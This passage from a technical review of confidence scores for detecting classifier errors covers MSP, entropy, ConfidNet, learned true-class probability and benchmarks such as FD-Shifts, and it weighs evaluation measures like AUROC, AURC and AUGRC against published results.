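where j runs from 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n, and s is the number of thresholds tried. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. Dividing δ by s allows for the fact that each extra threshold is another chance to be misled by luck.

With 25,000 labelled examples, the search tries 15 thresholds. If δ is 0.001 and the classifier makes no errors on the 1,000 examples it accepts, the bound on its error rate is still 0.96%.

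The guarantee requires the new inputs to come from the same source as the labelled examples. MSP doesn't have to be calibrated, or even be a good score, since a poor score would only reduce the coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet with δ = 0.001, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and as many to test it. Their best-known result is for top-5 classification, in which a prediction is right if the true class is among the five most probable. With an error limit of 2%, a ResNet-50 accepted 59% of the test images and misclassified 1.9% of them. When only the most probable class counted, it accepted 26% with the same limit and 65% with a limit of 10%. They used the largest probability as the score for both tasks, although the sum of the five largest would be the natural score for top-5 errors.

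The published bounds appear to be too low for the stated confidence. In the top-5 test, the network accepted about 14,850 of the images used to choose the threshold and made about 269 errors on them. The formula gives a bound of about 2.3% for these counts, but the paper reports 2.0%. For a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 1%, the formula gives about 1.5% instead of the reported 0.99%. The error rates on the test images stayed below the limits in both cases. However, the claimed 99.9% guarantee would require higher thresholds and somewhat lower coverage.

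Geifman and El-Yaniv also compared MSP with dropout sampling, which measures uncertainty by the variance of the predicted class's probability over several runs. The two scores did almost equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with MSP and more than 20% with dropout sampling.

Both scores are computed from a classifier that has already been trained. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained a network to classify and reject inputs at the same time, and they report consistently lower error rates than earlier methods at a given coverage.

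### How ConfidNet estimates true-class probability

Corbière and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and tried to improve the score. They built ConfidNet, their network for estimating TCP, in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and then freeze its weights.
2. Attach five fully connected layers to the classifier's second-to-last layer. They end in a sigmoid function, which produces a number between 0 and 1.
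3. Train the new layers to minimise the squared difference between this number and the TCP of each training image.
4. Copy the part of the classifier that extracts features from the image, and continue training the copy together with the new layers. The learning rate is lower in this step, and dropout is switched off so that the copy doesn't drift too far from the original.

The original classifier still makes the predictions, so its accuracy doesn't change. The copy only helps to estimate confidence, but running it roughly doubles the computation for each image.

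The 2019 paper reports one set of results, and Corbière and colleagues averaged five training runs in 2020. The AUPR-error values, in percent, were:

| Dataset and classifier | MSP, 2019 | ConfidNet, 2019 | MSP, 2020 | ConfidNet, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.4 | 47.3 | 59.7 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.1 | 45.9 | 36.1 | 45.5 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.2 | 50.7 | 46.2 | 48.6 |
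| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.5 | 50.5 | – | – |

ConfidNet did better than MSP every time. The largest gain, on the small MNIST network, fell from 19.7 points to 12.5 in the second paper because the MSP result rose by almost ten points. That rise is far larger than the standard deviation between runs (1.7), so something else in the experiment probably changed.

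The gains look smaller on other measures. In the 2019 results, AUROC rose from 91.5 with MSP to 92.1 with ConfidNet on CIFAR-10, and from 85.7 to 86.3 on CIFAR-100. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct CIFAR-10 predictions also accepts 47.5% of the errors with MSP and 44.9% with ConfidNet.

The 2020 paper's table contains exceptions to its claim that ConfidNet beat every other method in every setting. On CIFAR-100, AURC was 0.101 for dropout sampling, 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.113 for MSP. Dropout sampling also changes the predictions and their accuracy, which affects AURC. The E-AURC of dropout sampling was lower than ConfidNet's by less than the variation between runs.

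Much of the benefit on CIFAR-100 came from the copied feature extractor. In the 2020 paper, ConfidNet's average AUPR-error was 71.3% before the fourth step, the same as MSP's, and 73.6% after it. This contradicts the paper's statement that the added layers alone give a significant improvement, although they did on the small MNIST network, reaching 44.5%. Corbière and colleagues write that ConfidNet also did better than an ensemble of two classifiers, which would be a fairer comparison given the computation ConfidNet needs.

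### The shortage of training errors

Corbière and colleagues got weaker results when they trained the confidence model with the correctness label as its target. They explained that an accurate classifier makes few errors for the model to learn from.

The 2020 paper tests two more ways to train on correct and wrong predictions. Focal loss gives more weight to harder examples, and a ranking loss penalises the model for ranking an error above a correct prediction.

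| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on TCP | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Cross-entropy on correct or wrong | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Focal loss on correct or wrong | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Ranking loss | 48.1% | 44.0% |

The comparison changes the target and the loss function at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using true-class probability as the target. A row for squared error on the correctness label would have isolated it. On SVHN, the 0.7-point lead over cross-entropy is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.1 points across ConfidNet's runs in the main results.

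The choice of training images made a much larger difference. Corbière and colleagues also tried holding out 10% of the images for ConfidNet, which avoids the inflated TCP of memorised images. The AUPR-error values in the 2020 paper, with MSP for comparison, were:

| Dataset and classifier | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 59.7% | 38.2% | 47.3% |
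| MNIST, small convolutional network | 45.5% | 31.9% | 36.1% |
| SVHN | 48.6% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 53.0% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 73.8% | 71.3% |

When trained on held-out images, ConfidNet did worse than MSP on both MNIST networks and on SVHN. A classifier that is right on 99% of digits makes only about 60 errors on 6,000 held-out images, too few for ConfidNet to learn from. The full training set has ten times as many images, and the classifier's errors on them were evidently still useful even though it had trained on those images.

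CIFAR-100 is the exception because its classifier was 95.6% accurate on the training images but only 66.0% accurate on held-out ones. The 5,000 held-out images therefore provided nearly as many errors (about 1,700) as the 45,000 training images (about 2,000), and these errors were more typical of those the classifier makes in use. Even so, ConfidNet improved by only 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

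An engineer could hold out more images, but the classifier would then have fewer to learn from. Corbière and colleagues say the small number of training errors limits their method, and they suggest creating more artificially, for example by distorting the images heavily.

### The argument against entropy

Corbière and colleagues first argued against entropy in 2019, using a two-class example in which a correct prediction with probabilities (0.65, 0.35) and a wrong one with (0.35, 0.65) have the same entropy. The two predictions also have the same MSP, as in the later three-class version, so the example gives no reason to prefer MSP to entropy.

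Two photographs of house numbers from SVHN make a better case. The classifier misread one and read the other correctly:

| | Misread | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, averaged over dropout runs | 0.787 | 0.786 |
| MSP | 0.596 | 0.816 |
| ConfidNet | 0.449 | 0.894 |

Entropy can't distinguish the two images, but MSP can, as the caption in the 2020 paper notes. If the entropy and MSP values describe the same output, then for the correctly read image the remaining 0.184 of the probability must be spread over at least six other digits, which raises entropy without making any one of them likely. The earlier comparison of outputs A and B illustrated this weakness of entropy, but a single pair of images chosen for illustration doesn't show how often it matters.

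The experiments use entropy only together with dropout sampling. In 2019 this combination had a slightly higher AUPR-error than MSP on CIFAR-10 (46.4% against 45.4%) and CIFAR-100 (72.6% against 72.0%), and a lower one on SVHN (43.9% against 48.2%). These differences could come from either the entropy or the dropout.

The 2020 paper also compares all three measures indirectly. A network learns to label every pixel of a street scene from video-game images, then adapts to unlabelled photographs of real streets. It labels the photographs itself, and a confidence score determines which labels to keep for further training. The results are given as mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. A method that selects labels by MSP reached 48.5%, one that uses entropy reached 48.6%, plain ConfidNet reached 47.6%,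 and ConfidNet's extended version reached 49.9%. The extended version analyses the image at several scales and has extra training to make its confidence maps similar for game images and photographs. The methods differ in other ways too, so the near-tie between MSP and entropy is only weak evidence about how the two scores compare.

### Dirichlet networks

Changing the classifier can also make TCP easier to learn. Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, uses a classifier that outputs a positive number for each class and divides each by their total to get the probabilities. The outputs (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) both give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the larger outputs represent more evidence for those probabilities. The training loss penalises evidence for wrong classes. When this network makes an error, its TCP is usually below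 1/K, and a TCP that low guarantees that the prediction is wrong.

A confidence network then learns to predict TCP. Its loss adds a penalty to the squared error if the estimate for a correct prediction falls below a limit just above 1/K, or if the estimate for an error rises above a slightly lower limit. The AUPR-error values, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Standard network, MSP | Standard network, learned TCP | Dirichlet network, MSP | Dirichlet network, learned TCP |
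|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 47.1 | 46.4 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 classes | 62.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 | 73.2 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 83.5 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 |

Learned TCP did better than MSP in seven of the eight comparisons where both used the same classifier. Its gain of nearly 20 points with the standard CIFAR-10 network is about four times what Corbière and colleagues found with VGG16, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the classifier.

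It is less clear that the Dirichlet network is better than the standard one. AUPR-error is higher for a classifier that makes more errors, and Tsiligkaridis doesn't list the accuracies. AUROC is less affected by the number of errors, and it is slightly higher for the standard network with learned TCP on the two datasets with the most classes, grouped CIFAR-100 (88.7% compared with 88.1%) and TinyImageNet (87.1% compared with 87.0%).

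### The test on ImageNet

The largest early test of learned TCP went badly. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained confidence models on the 1.2 million ImageNet training images and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier built from the attention layers common in language models, in all four combinations of classifier and confidence model. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

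| Confidence model | Classifier | TCP | Correct or wrong, cross-entropy | Correct or wrong, steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT | 60.1 | 51.6 | 73.7 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT | 55.6 | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

With cross-entropy, the confidence models barely did better than chance. Luo and colleagues attribute this to how few of the training images were misclassified, which lets a model do well by treating every prediction as correct. TCP did better with the same images, which is consistent with the idea that a graded target helps when errors are scarce.

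Their own steep slope loss did best, although it uses only the correctness label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has a maximum value, and it penalises the model more for trusting an error than for distrusting a correct prediction. With the settings for the ViT confidence model, the maximum penalty is about 20 for trusting an error and about 2.4 for distrusting a correct prediction. The choice of loss can therefore matter more than the choice between TCP and the correctness label.

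Luo and colleagues also emphasise that the TCP models identified 0% of the errors, but this result comes mostly from the threshold. They count an error as identified only if the estimated TCP is no higher than 1/K, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. A model that predicts the average TCP of similar images would almost never give an estimate that low. On CIFAR-10, the TCP model also identified 0% of the errors by this rule, even though its AUROC was 92.1%, so an operator would choose a higher threshold.

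Luo and colleagues' AUPR-error values for ImageNet are probably wrong. The ViT classifier misclassifies 16.1% of the images, so a random score would have an AUPR-error of about 16%, but the ViT confidence model trained with the steep slope loss has 10.3%. The values also fall as AUROC rises, as would happen if the calculation ranked the predictions in reverse. Luo and colleagues attribute the low values to the share of scores on each side of the threshold, but AUPR depends only on the order of the scores.

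The ImageNet table doesn't include MSP, so it doesn't show whether any of the trained models detects errors better than MSP does. The coverages and error rates that Geifman and El-Yaniv published for their ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison. If that network's overall error rate is about 26%, their figures give an AUROC of about 85% for MSP. On the different ResNet-50 in the table, learned TCP reaches 62.7% and the steep slope loss 67.9%. The gap is large enough that MSP would probably have ranked errors better than any of the trained models.

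### Newer targets based on true-class probability

Researchers still use ConfidNet's approach. *PPGF* (2025), a time-series forecasting method, includes a classification step and trains a confidence network to estimate that step's TCP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include ConfidNet among the training methods in their study of OOD detection and describe its output as a calibrated confidence score. This overstates what the score measures, because expected TCP is not the probability that the prediction is correct.

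Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, change the target itself. They criticise TCP because correct and wrong predictions can have the same value, and the ratio of TCP to MSP because it approaches 1 for an error in which the true class comes a close second. Their target is 1 for every correct prediction. For an error it is

TCP_α = p_true / (p_predicted + p_true + α)

where p_true and p_predicted are the softmax probabilities of the true and predicted classes, and α is zero or more. For an error with p_true = 0.40 and p_predicted = 0.55, the ratio is 0.73, while the new target is 0.42 with α = 0 and 0.21 with α = 1. The predicted class always has the higher probability and the two can't add to more than 1, so the target for an error is always below 1/(2(1 + α)). This limit doesn't depend on the number of classes.

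Like TCP, the new target requires the label, so a confidence model can at best predict its average for similar inputs. If the softmax output equals the posterior and α = 0, that average is 0.74 for output A (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.65 for output B (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). A perfectly trained model would still rank A above B, although B is more likely to be right. The ranking becomes correct once α is slightly above 2. As α grows, the targets for errors shrink toward zero and the method approaches squared-error training on the correctness label.

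Singh and colleagues applied the method to a network that identifies the raga, or melodic framework, in recordings of Indian classical music. Rejecting the least confident 8% of predictions raised macro-F1 from 0.89 to 0.98. They report that the new target consistently detected errors better than earlier targets, both in identifying ragas and in detecting melodic ornaments moment by moment. The confidence model was less reliable on a second collection of recordings, but retraining it with labels for 5% of that collection largely restored its performance.

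## Benchmarks that test all the measures under one protocol

The early experiments used different networks, datasets and performance measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2022, two research groups each tested many confidence scores under a single protocol, one on a broad range of images and the other on medical images. Neither found a score that consistently beat the softmax baseline. They disagreed about how to measure performance, and the choice of measure affects the results of any method that changes the classifier.

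### How AUROC can favour a worse system

A method that changes the classifier also changes which predictions are errors, so AUROC effectively gives each such method its own test set.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and each of its 100 errors has higher confidence than exactly 180 of the correct predictions. AUROC is 0.80. A new training method then makes the 100 least confident correct predictions wrong and leaves every confidence score unchanged. Each original error now has higher confidence than only 80 of the 800 remaining correct predictions, and each new error has lower confidence than all 800. AUROC rises to 0.95, although accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% and no threshold accepts fewer errors than before.

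AURC, which Jaeger and colleagues prefer, can't improve in this example, because at every coverage level the accepted predictions contain at least as many errors as before.

In a comparison on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than MSP averaged over 50 dropout runs (88.9% compared with 87.5%). But dropout averaging raised the classifier's accuracy to 75.5%, compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet's classifier. AURC, multiplied by 1,000 here and below, was 67.0 for dropout averaging and 72.7 for ConfidNet. An operator would get fewer undetected errors from dropout averaging, despite its lower AUROC.

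### The design of FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues call their benchmark FD-Shifts. It uses six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes) and CAMELYON (tissue samples with or without a tumour). Besides ordinary test images, it includes three kinds of shift:

- In a sub-class shift, the classes are familiar but the examples come from new subgroups, such as unseen breeds of an animal or tissue from another hospital.
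- In a corruption shift, noise, blur and similar distortions degrade the CIFAR images. There are 15 types, each at five intensities.
- In a new-class shift, the images belong to classes the network has never seen. They may resemble the training images, like held-out animal species, or come from an unrelated dataset.

For new-class shifts, every unfamiliar image counts as an error. Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar images that the network misclassifies, so flagging them does not affect how a score is rated.

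The benchmark tested twelve scores on convolutional networks: a small network for SVHN, a VGG-13 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for the other three datasets. It also tested nine scores on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Most results are averages over five training runs.

### Results on ordinary test images

The AURC values for the convolutional networks were:

| Dataset | MSP | Entropy | ConfidNet | MSP averaged over dropout runs |
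|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 62.7 | 143 | 52.6 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.21 | 8.30 | 7.79 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.59 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 |

Dropout averaging beat plain MSP on all six datasets, but it required running the network 50 times per image. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the baseline across a realistic range of conditions, counting both plain MSP and dropout averaging as softmax baselines.

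ConfidNet's results varied most. On CAMELYON its AURC was half that of MSP, and its AUROC was 95.6%, compared with 89.2% for MSP. On iWildCam its AUROC was only 70.8%, compared with 89.1% for MSP, although the two classifiers were almost equally accurate. Short training may have contributed to the iWildCam result, as the confidence network had 5 passes through the data and 3 more for fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 for the CIFAR networks. But the CAMELYON network had only 3 passes and 1 more for fine-tuning, so training time can't be the whole explanation.

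Entropy appears to do worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 mainly because the two scores were tested on different classifiers. For each score, Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to decide whether to train the network with dropout. They chose a network without dropout (75.1% accurate) for MSP and one with dropout (73.3% accurate) for entropy. AUROC was 87.4% for both scores. In a separate test on a network that was also 73.3% accurate, MSP had an AURC of 77.4, almost equal to entropy's 77.0.

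Dropout averaging allows a fairer comparison, because both scores come from the same averaged probabilities. MSP did at least as well as entropy on all six datasets. The largest difference was again on CIFAR-100, where MSP had an AURC of 67.0 and an AUROC of 87.5%, compared with 72.4 and 85.6% for entropy. Averaging many runs probably spreads small amounts of probability over more of the 100 classes, which affects entropy much more than MSP.

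On the transformer, MSP and entropy gave nearly equal results in every test. Both had an AURC of 14.2 on CIFAR-100, a fifth of MSP's AURC with the convolutional network. Most of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 91.6%, while AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 90.3%.

### Results under distribution shift

For the CIFAR-100 transformer, Jaeger and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The AURC values were:

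| Test images | MSP | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 68.6 | 83.4 |
| New sub-classes | 70.0 | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 236 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 254 | 222 |
| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 455 | 470 |

MSP and entropy did best when the images belonged to known classes. The Mahalanobis distance was better for two of the three sources of new classes. The largest logit did better than MSP, entropy and the Mahalanobis distance on SVHN's house numbers, with an AURC of 452. The ranking also changed between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the nine scores at spotting held-out digits and the worst at spotting held-out animal species.

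The values for new classes are high partly because most of the test images count as errors by definition. With SVHN as the source, the network can classify only 24% of the images correctly. A perfect ranking would still have an AURC of about 416, and a random one about 759, so MSP's 456 is a fairly good result.

When MSP and entropy were computed from the same classifier, entropy was usually better at separating new classes, but by less than one point of AUROC. The gap was much larger, 91.0% compared with 84.3%, when the CIFAR-100 convolutional networks were tested on TinyImageNet. The two measures were computed from different networks in that test, so the gap may have little to do with entropy.

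Dropout averaging was less dependable under shift. On tissue from a new hospital, its AURC with the transformer was 304, compared with 62.5 for plain MSP. The transformer used for dropout averaging classified 60.5% of those samples correctly, compared with 83.4% for the one used for plain MSP. The two transformers were also trained with different settings, so dropout may not have caused the higher AURC.

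FD-Shifts did not support the idea that different uncertainty measures detect different kinds of uncertainty. In theory, mutual information between dropout runs reflects what the model hasn't learned, while the average entropy of the individual runs reflects noise in the data, so mutual information should be better at detecting new classes. But when the CIFAR-10 convolutional network was given house numbers, mutual information did worse, with an AURC of 453 compared with 429 for average entropy.

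Shift damages calibration more than ranking. On corrupted images, the CIFAR-10 convolutional network's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.16, while AUROC fell from 93.7% to 86.5%. With house numbers as new classes, the calibration error was 0.57 but AUROC was 95.8%. Shift also makes thresholds unreliable. Jaeger and colleagues applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15%. The error rate was almost exactly on target for ordinary images but not for corrupted ones.

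### Rounding errors in MSP

Limited numerical precision can round an MSP very close to 1 to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the largest logit exceeds the second-largest by about 17, or slightly more if many other logits are close to the second-largest. The limit is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit. Two images with logit gaps of 20 and 30 both get an MSP of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so MSP can't show which is more certain.

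Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and MSP's performance dropped. To their surprise, the usual 32-bit setting was also affected. For the transformer, they found:

| Dataset | MSP values rounded to 1 in 32-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| BREEDS | 53% | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
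| SVHN | 47% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 79.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| CAMELYON | 15% | 88.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Rounding matters only if errors and correct predictions end up with the same value. On CAMELYON, 15% of the values rounded to 1 without any visible loss, presumably because almost all of those predictions were right. The convolutional networks' predictions were less confident, and 32-bit arithmetic lowered their AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

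Ties also limit which thresholds an operator can choose. With the 32-bit CIFAR-10 transformer, the 82% of images with an MSP of 1 must all be accepted or all rejected, so 50% coverage is impossible. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) makes the same point about language models used as classifiers, where the number of distinct score values limits the available thresholds however well the score ranks predictions.

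Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Conversion is cleaner because temperature scaling can itself change the ranking. Another option is to add up the probabilities of every class except the predicted one. This sum equals 1 − MSP, and computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1.

Entropy benefits from the same precision near 0 because it includes the tiny probabilities of the other classes. It can differ between two outputs whose MSPs both round to 1, so a 32-bit comparison could make entropy look better than MSP for purely numerical reasons. In the 64-bit results, both measures had an AURC of 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 transformer.

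Earlier programs for computing AURC also handled ties badly. Geifman and El-Yaniv's code ranked tied predictions arbitrarily, which added noise. In Corbière and colleagues' code, the risk could drop to zero below the lowest coverage a score could reach, which gave scores with many ties at the top an AURC that was too low.

### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine methods on six medical datasets. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks and repeated each training run with five random seeds. The table lists the classification performance of a single network and of an ensemble of three:

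| Dataset | Classes | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | 11 | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Colon tissue | 9 | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Kidney cells | 8 | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 3 | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 2 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The values are accuracies for the first four datasets. For the two-class datasets, they are AUROCs for separating diseased from healthy patients (or, for eye disease, sight-threatening cases from the rest).

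The methods included the softmax baseline, ConfidNet, DOCTOR's Gini score, dropout sampling and the ensemble. Two others, Laplace and SWAG, approximate a range of plausible network weights instead of using a single set. The last two, TrustScore and DUQ, use distances between internal features.

No method beat the softmax baseline consistently. Bernhardt and colleagues reached the same conclusion with two other architectures, though they left ConfidNet, SWAG and DUQ out of those tests because they required too much computation. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes poorly.

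Error detection was useful but not nearly good enough for a hospital to rely on. AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

For pneumonia and eye disease, Bernhardt and colleagues used the probability of the diagnosed class as the baseline, which is not always MSP. They set the diagnostic threshold to give 20% false alarms on validation images, so a network could diagnose pneumonia at a probability of, say, 0.3. The confidence score would then be 0.3, while MSP would be 0.7. If the probabilities are accurate, 0.3 is the better score because it is the chance that the diagnosis is right.

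Bernhardt and colleagues preferred AUROC to risk-coverage curves because a more accurate classifier has a lower curve even if its confidence score ranks errors no better. AUROC is a sound choice for comparing scores computed from the same classifier, such as MSP, ConfidNet and the Gini score. But ensembles, SWAG and DUQ change the predictions, so Jaeger and colleagues' objection applies to them. An ensemble that corrects mostly the easily detected errors would have a lower AUROC, but the hospital would have fewer undetected errors. Ensembles could therefore still be the safer system, even though they weren't found to improve ranking consistently.

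### Margin and entropy on text from new authors

Yona, Feder and Laish (2022), in *Useful Confidence Measures*, reached a conclusion more favourable to entropy. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their text, and tested it on reviews by people who didn't appear in the training data. They converted entropy to a confidence score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum, log 5, and subtracting the result from 1.

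They trained the model in three ways. Standard training minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for patterns that hold across reviewers, and GroupDRO concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. The calibration errors, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | MSP | Margin | Entropy | MSP, scaled | Margin, scaled | Entropy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
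| Standard | 10.71 | 10.70 | 2.70 | 1.99 | 10.38 | 1.42 |
| IRM | 17.08 | 12.76 | 8.30 | 2.71 | 7.23 | 2.06 |
| GroupDRO | 5.73 | 15.86 | 4.87 | 1.92 | 13.79 | 2.56 |

For the scaled columns, Yona and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each measure, using reviews by familiar reviewers. Without scaling, entropy had the lowest error for all three models. With scaling, entropy had the lowest error for two models and MSP had the lowest for the third.

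These results concern calibration, not ranking, so they don't contradict FD-Shifts. The entropy score is usually lower than MSP, which partly cancels the network's overconfidence. For the output (0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), MSP is 0.80 and the entropy score is 0.52. If the network is right on 55% of such reviews, entropy looks well calibrated and MSP doesn't, but at 80% the reverse is true. Much of entropy's advantage without temperature scaling could therefore come from its scores happening to be lower, which would explain why the advantage nearly disappears once each measure has its own temperature.

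Yona and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how much the actual error rate varies between groups of reviews with different scores. Sharpness is closer to ranking, because a score that can't separate errors from correct predictions has no sharpness. After scaling, entropy was sharper than MSP for all three models. This suggests entropy may rank errors slightly better on this task, but Yona and colleagues didn't report AUROC or AURC, so the advantage can't be compared with the FD-Shifts results.

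They argue intuitively for using more than the top probability. If two outputs both have an MSP of 0.9, they expect the one with the remaining 0.1 on a single class to deserve more confidence than the one that spreads it over nine classes, because the network has narrowed the choice to two classes. Cattelan and Silva's case of a network that spreads leftover probability over classes it has effectively ruled out suggests the opposite. Which intuition is right for an inaccurate network depends on how its training distributes the small probabilities, which can differ between a five-class text model and a 1,000-class image model.

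### The dispute over AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argued against AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, two years after FD-Shifts. Jaeger, who led the FD-Shifts work, is a co-author. They object that AURC weights confident errors so heavily that it can give a better score to a system that is both less accurate and worse at ranking errors.

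Suppose two systems each make 20 predictions, ranked from most to least confident. The first makes three errors, at ranks 1, 19 and 20. The second makes four, at ranks 11 to 14.

| Measure | First system | Second system | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% | first |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 | first |
| AURC | 0.188 | 0.108 | second |
| AUGRC | 0.054 | 0.080 | first |

A single confident error accounts for almost all of the first system's AURC. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC as the replacement. If a is the classifier's accuracy, it equals

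AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Higher accuracy and higher AUROC each lower it, so it can't produce the reversal in the table. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong and yet ranks above another randomly chosen one. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance that, in a random pair, both predictions are wrong or the wrong one outranks the right one, but that chance is twice as large.)

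If all the scores use the same classifier, the accuracy a is fixed and AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. If the classifiers differ, AUGRC also reflects their accuracy. It therefore compares rankings fairly, as Bernhardt and colleagues wanted, and counts the extra errors a method causes, as Jaeger and colleagues demanded.

AURC's ranking in the example is partly justified, though, because an operator who accepts only the ten most confident predictions gets one error from the first system and none from the second. The first system has fewer errors only when the operator accepts twelve or more. AURC suits applications that will reject most inputs, and AUGRC is a better overall measure when the coverage is unknown.

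Some confident errors are also labelling mistakes, which can distort AURC. Traub and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network where the entropy of averaged dropout runs had a better AURC than DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network with an option to abstain, even though DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking. A handful of DeepGamblers' 446 errors had very high confidence, and the images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In a test set of 9,000 images, one such error ranked 100th by confidence adds about 0.5 to AURC on the scale used here. The difference between MSP and ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.3, so a single bad label could reverse it.

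Traub and colleagues repeated the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores, including some with temperature scaling. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. The team resampled each test set 500 times and found the rankings stable under both measures, so random variation in the test images doesn't explain the changes.

The change of measure makes little difference to MSP, entropy and ConfidNet. Putting the accuracies and AUROCs that Jaeger and colleagues published for the convolutional networks into the formula gives these approximate AUGRC values, again multiplied by 1,000:

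| Dataset | MSP | Entropy | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 48 | 48 | 82 |
| BREEDS | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| CAMELYON | 7.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| SVHN | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Apart from ties, the measures rank in the same order as with AURC on every dataset. Entropy's worse result on CIFAR-100 still comes from the less accurate classifier.

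### Newer tests

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's 2025 comparison agrees with FD-Shifts that simple scores based on the class probabilities are best at detecting ordinary errors.

The strongest recent claim against MSP comes from *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024), which uses information from outside the classifier. It uses a language model to list visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers for a cat. It then trains a second network to match images to these attributes, with the help of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. If the second network's class probabilities differ greatly from those of the original classifier, the original classifier has likely made an error.

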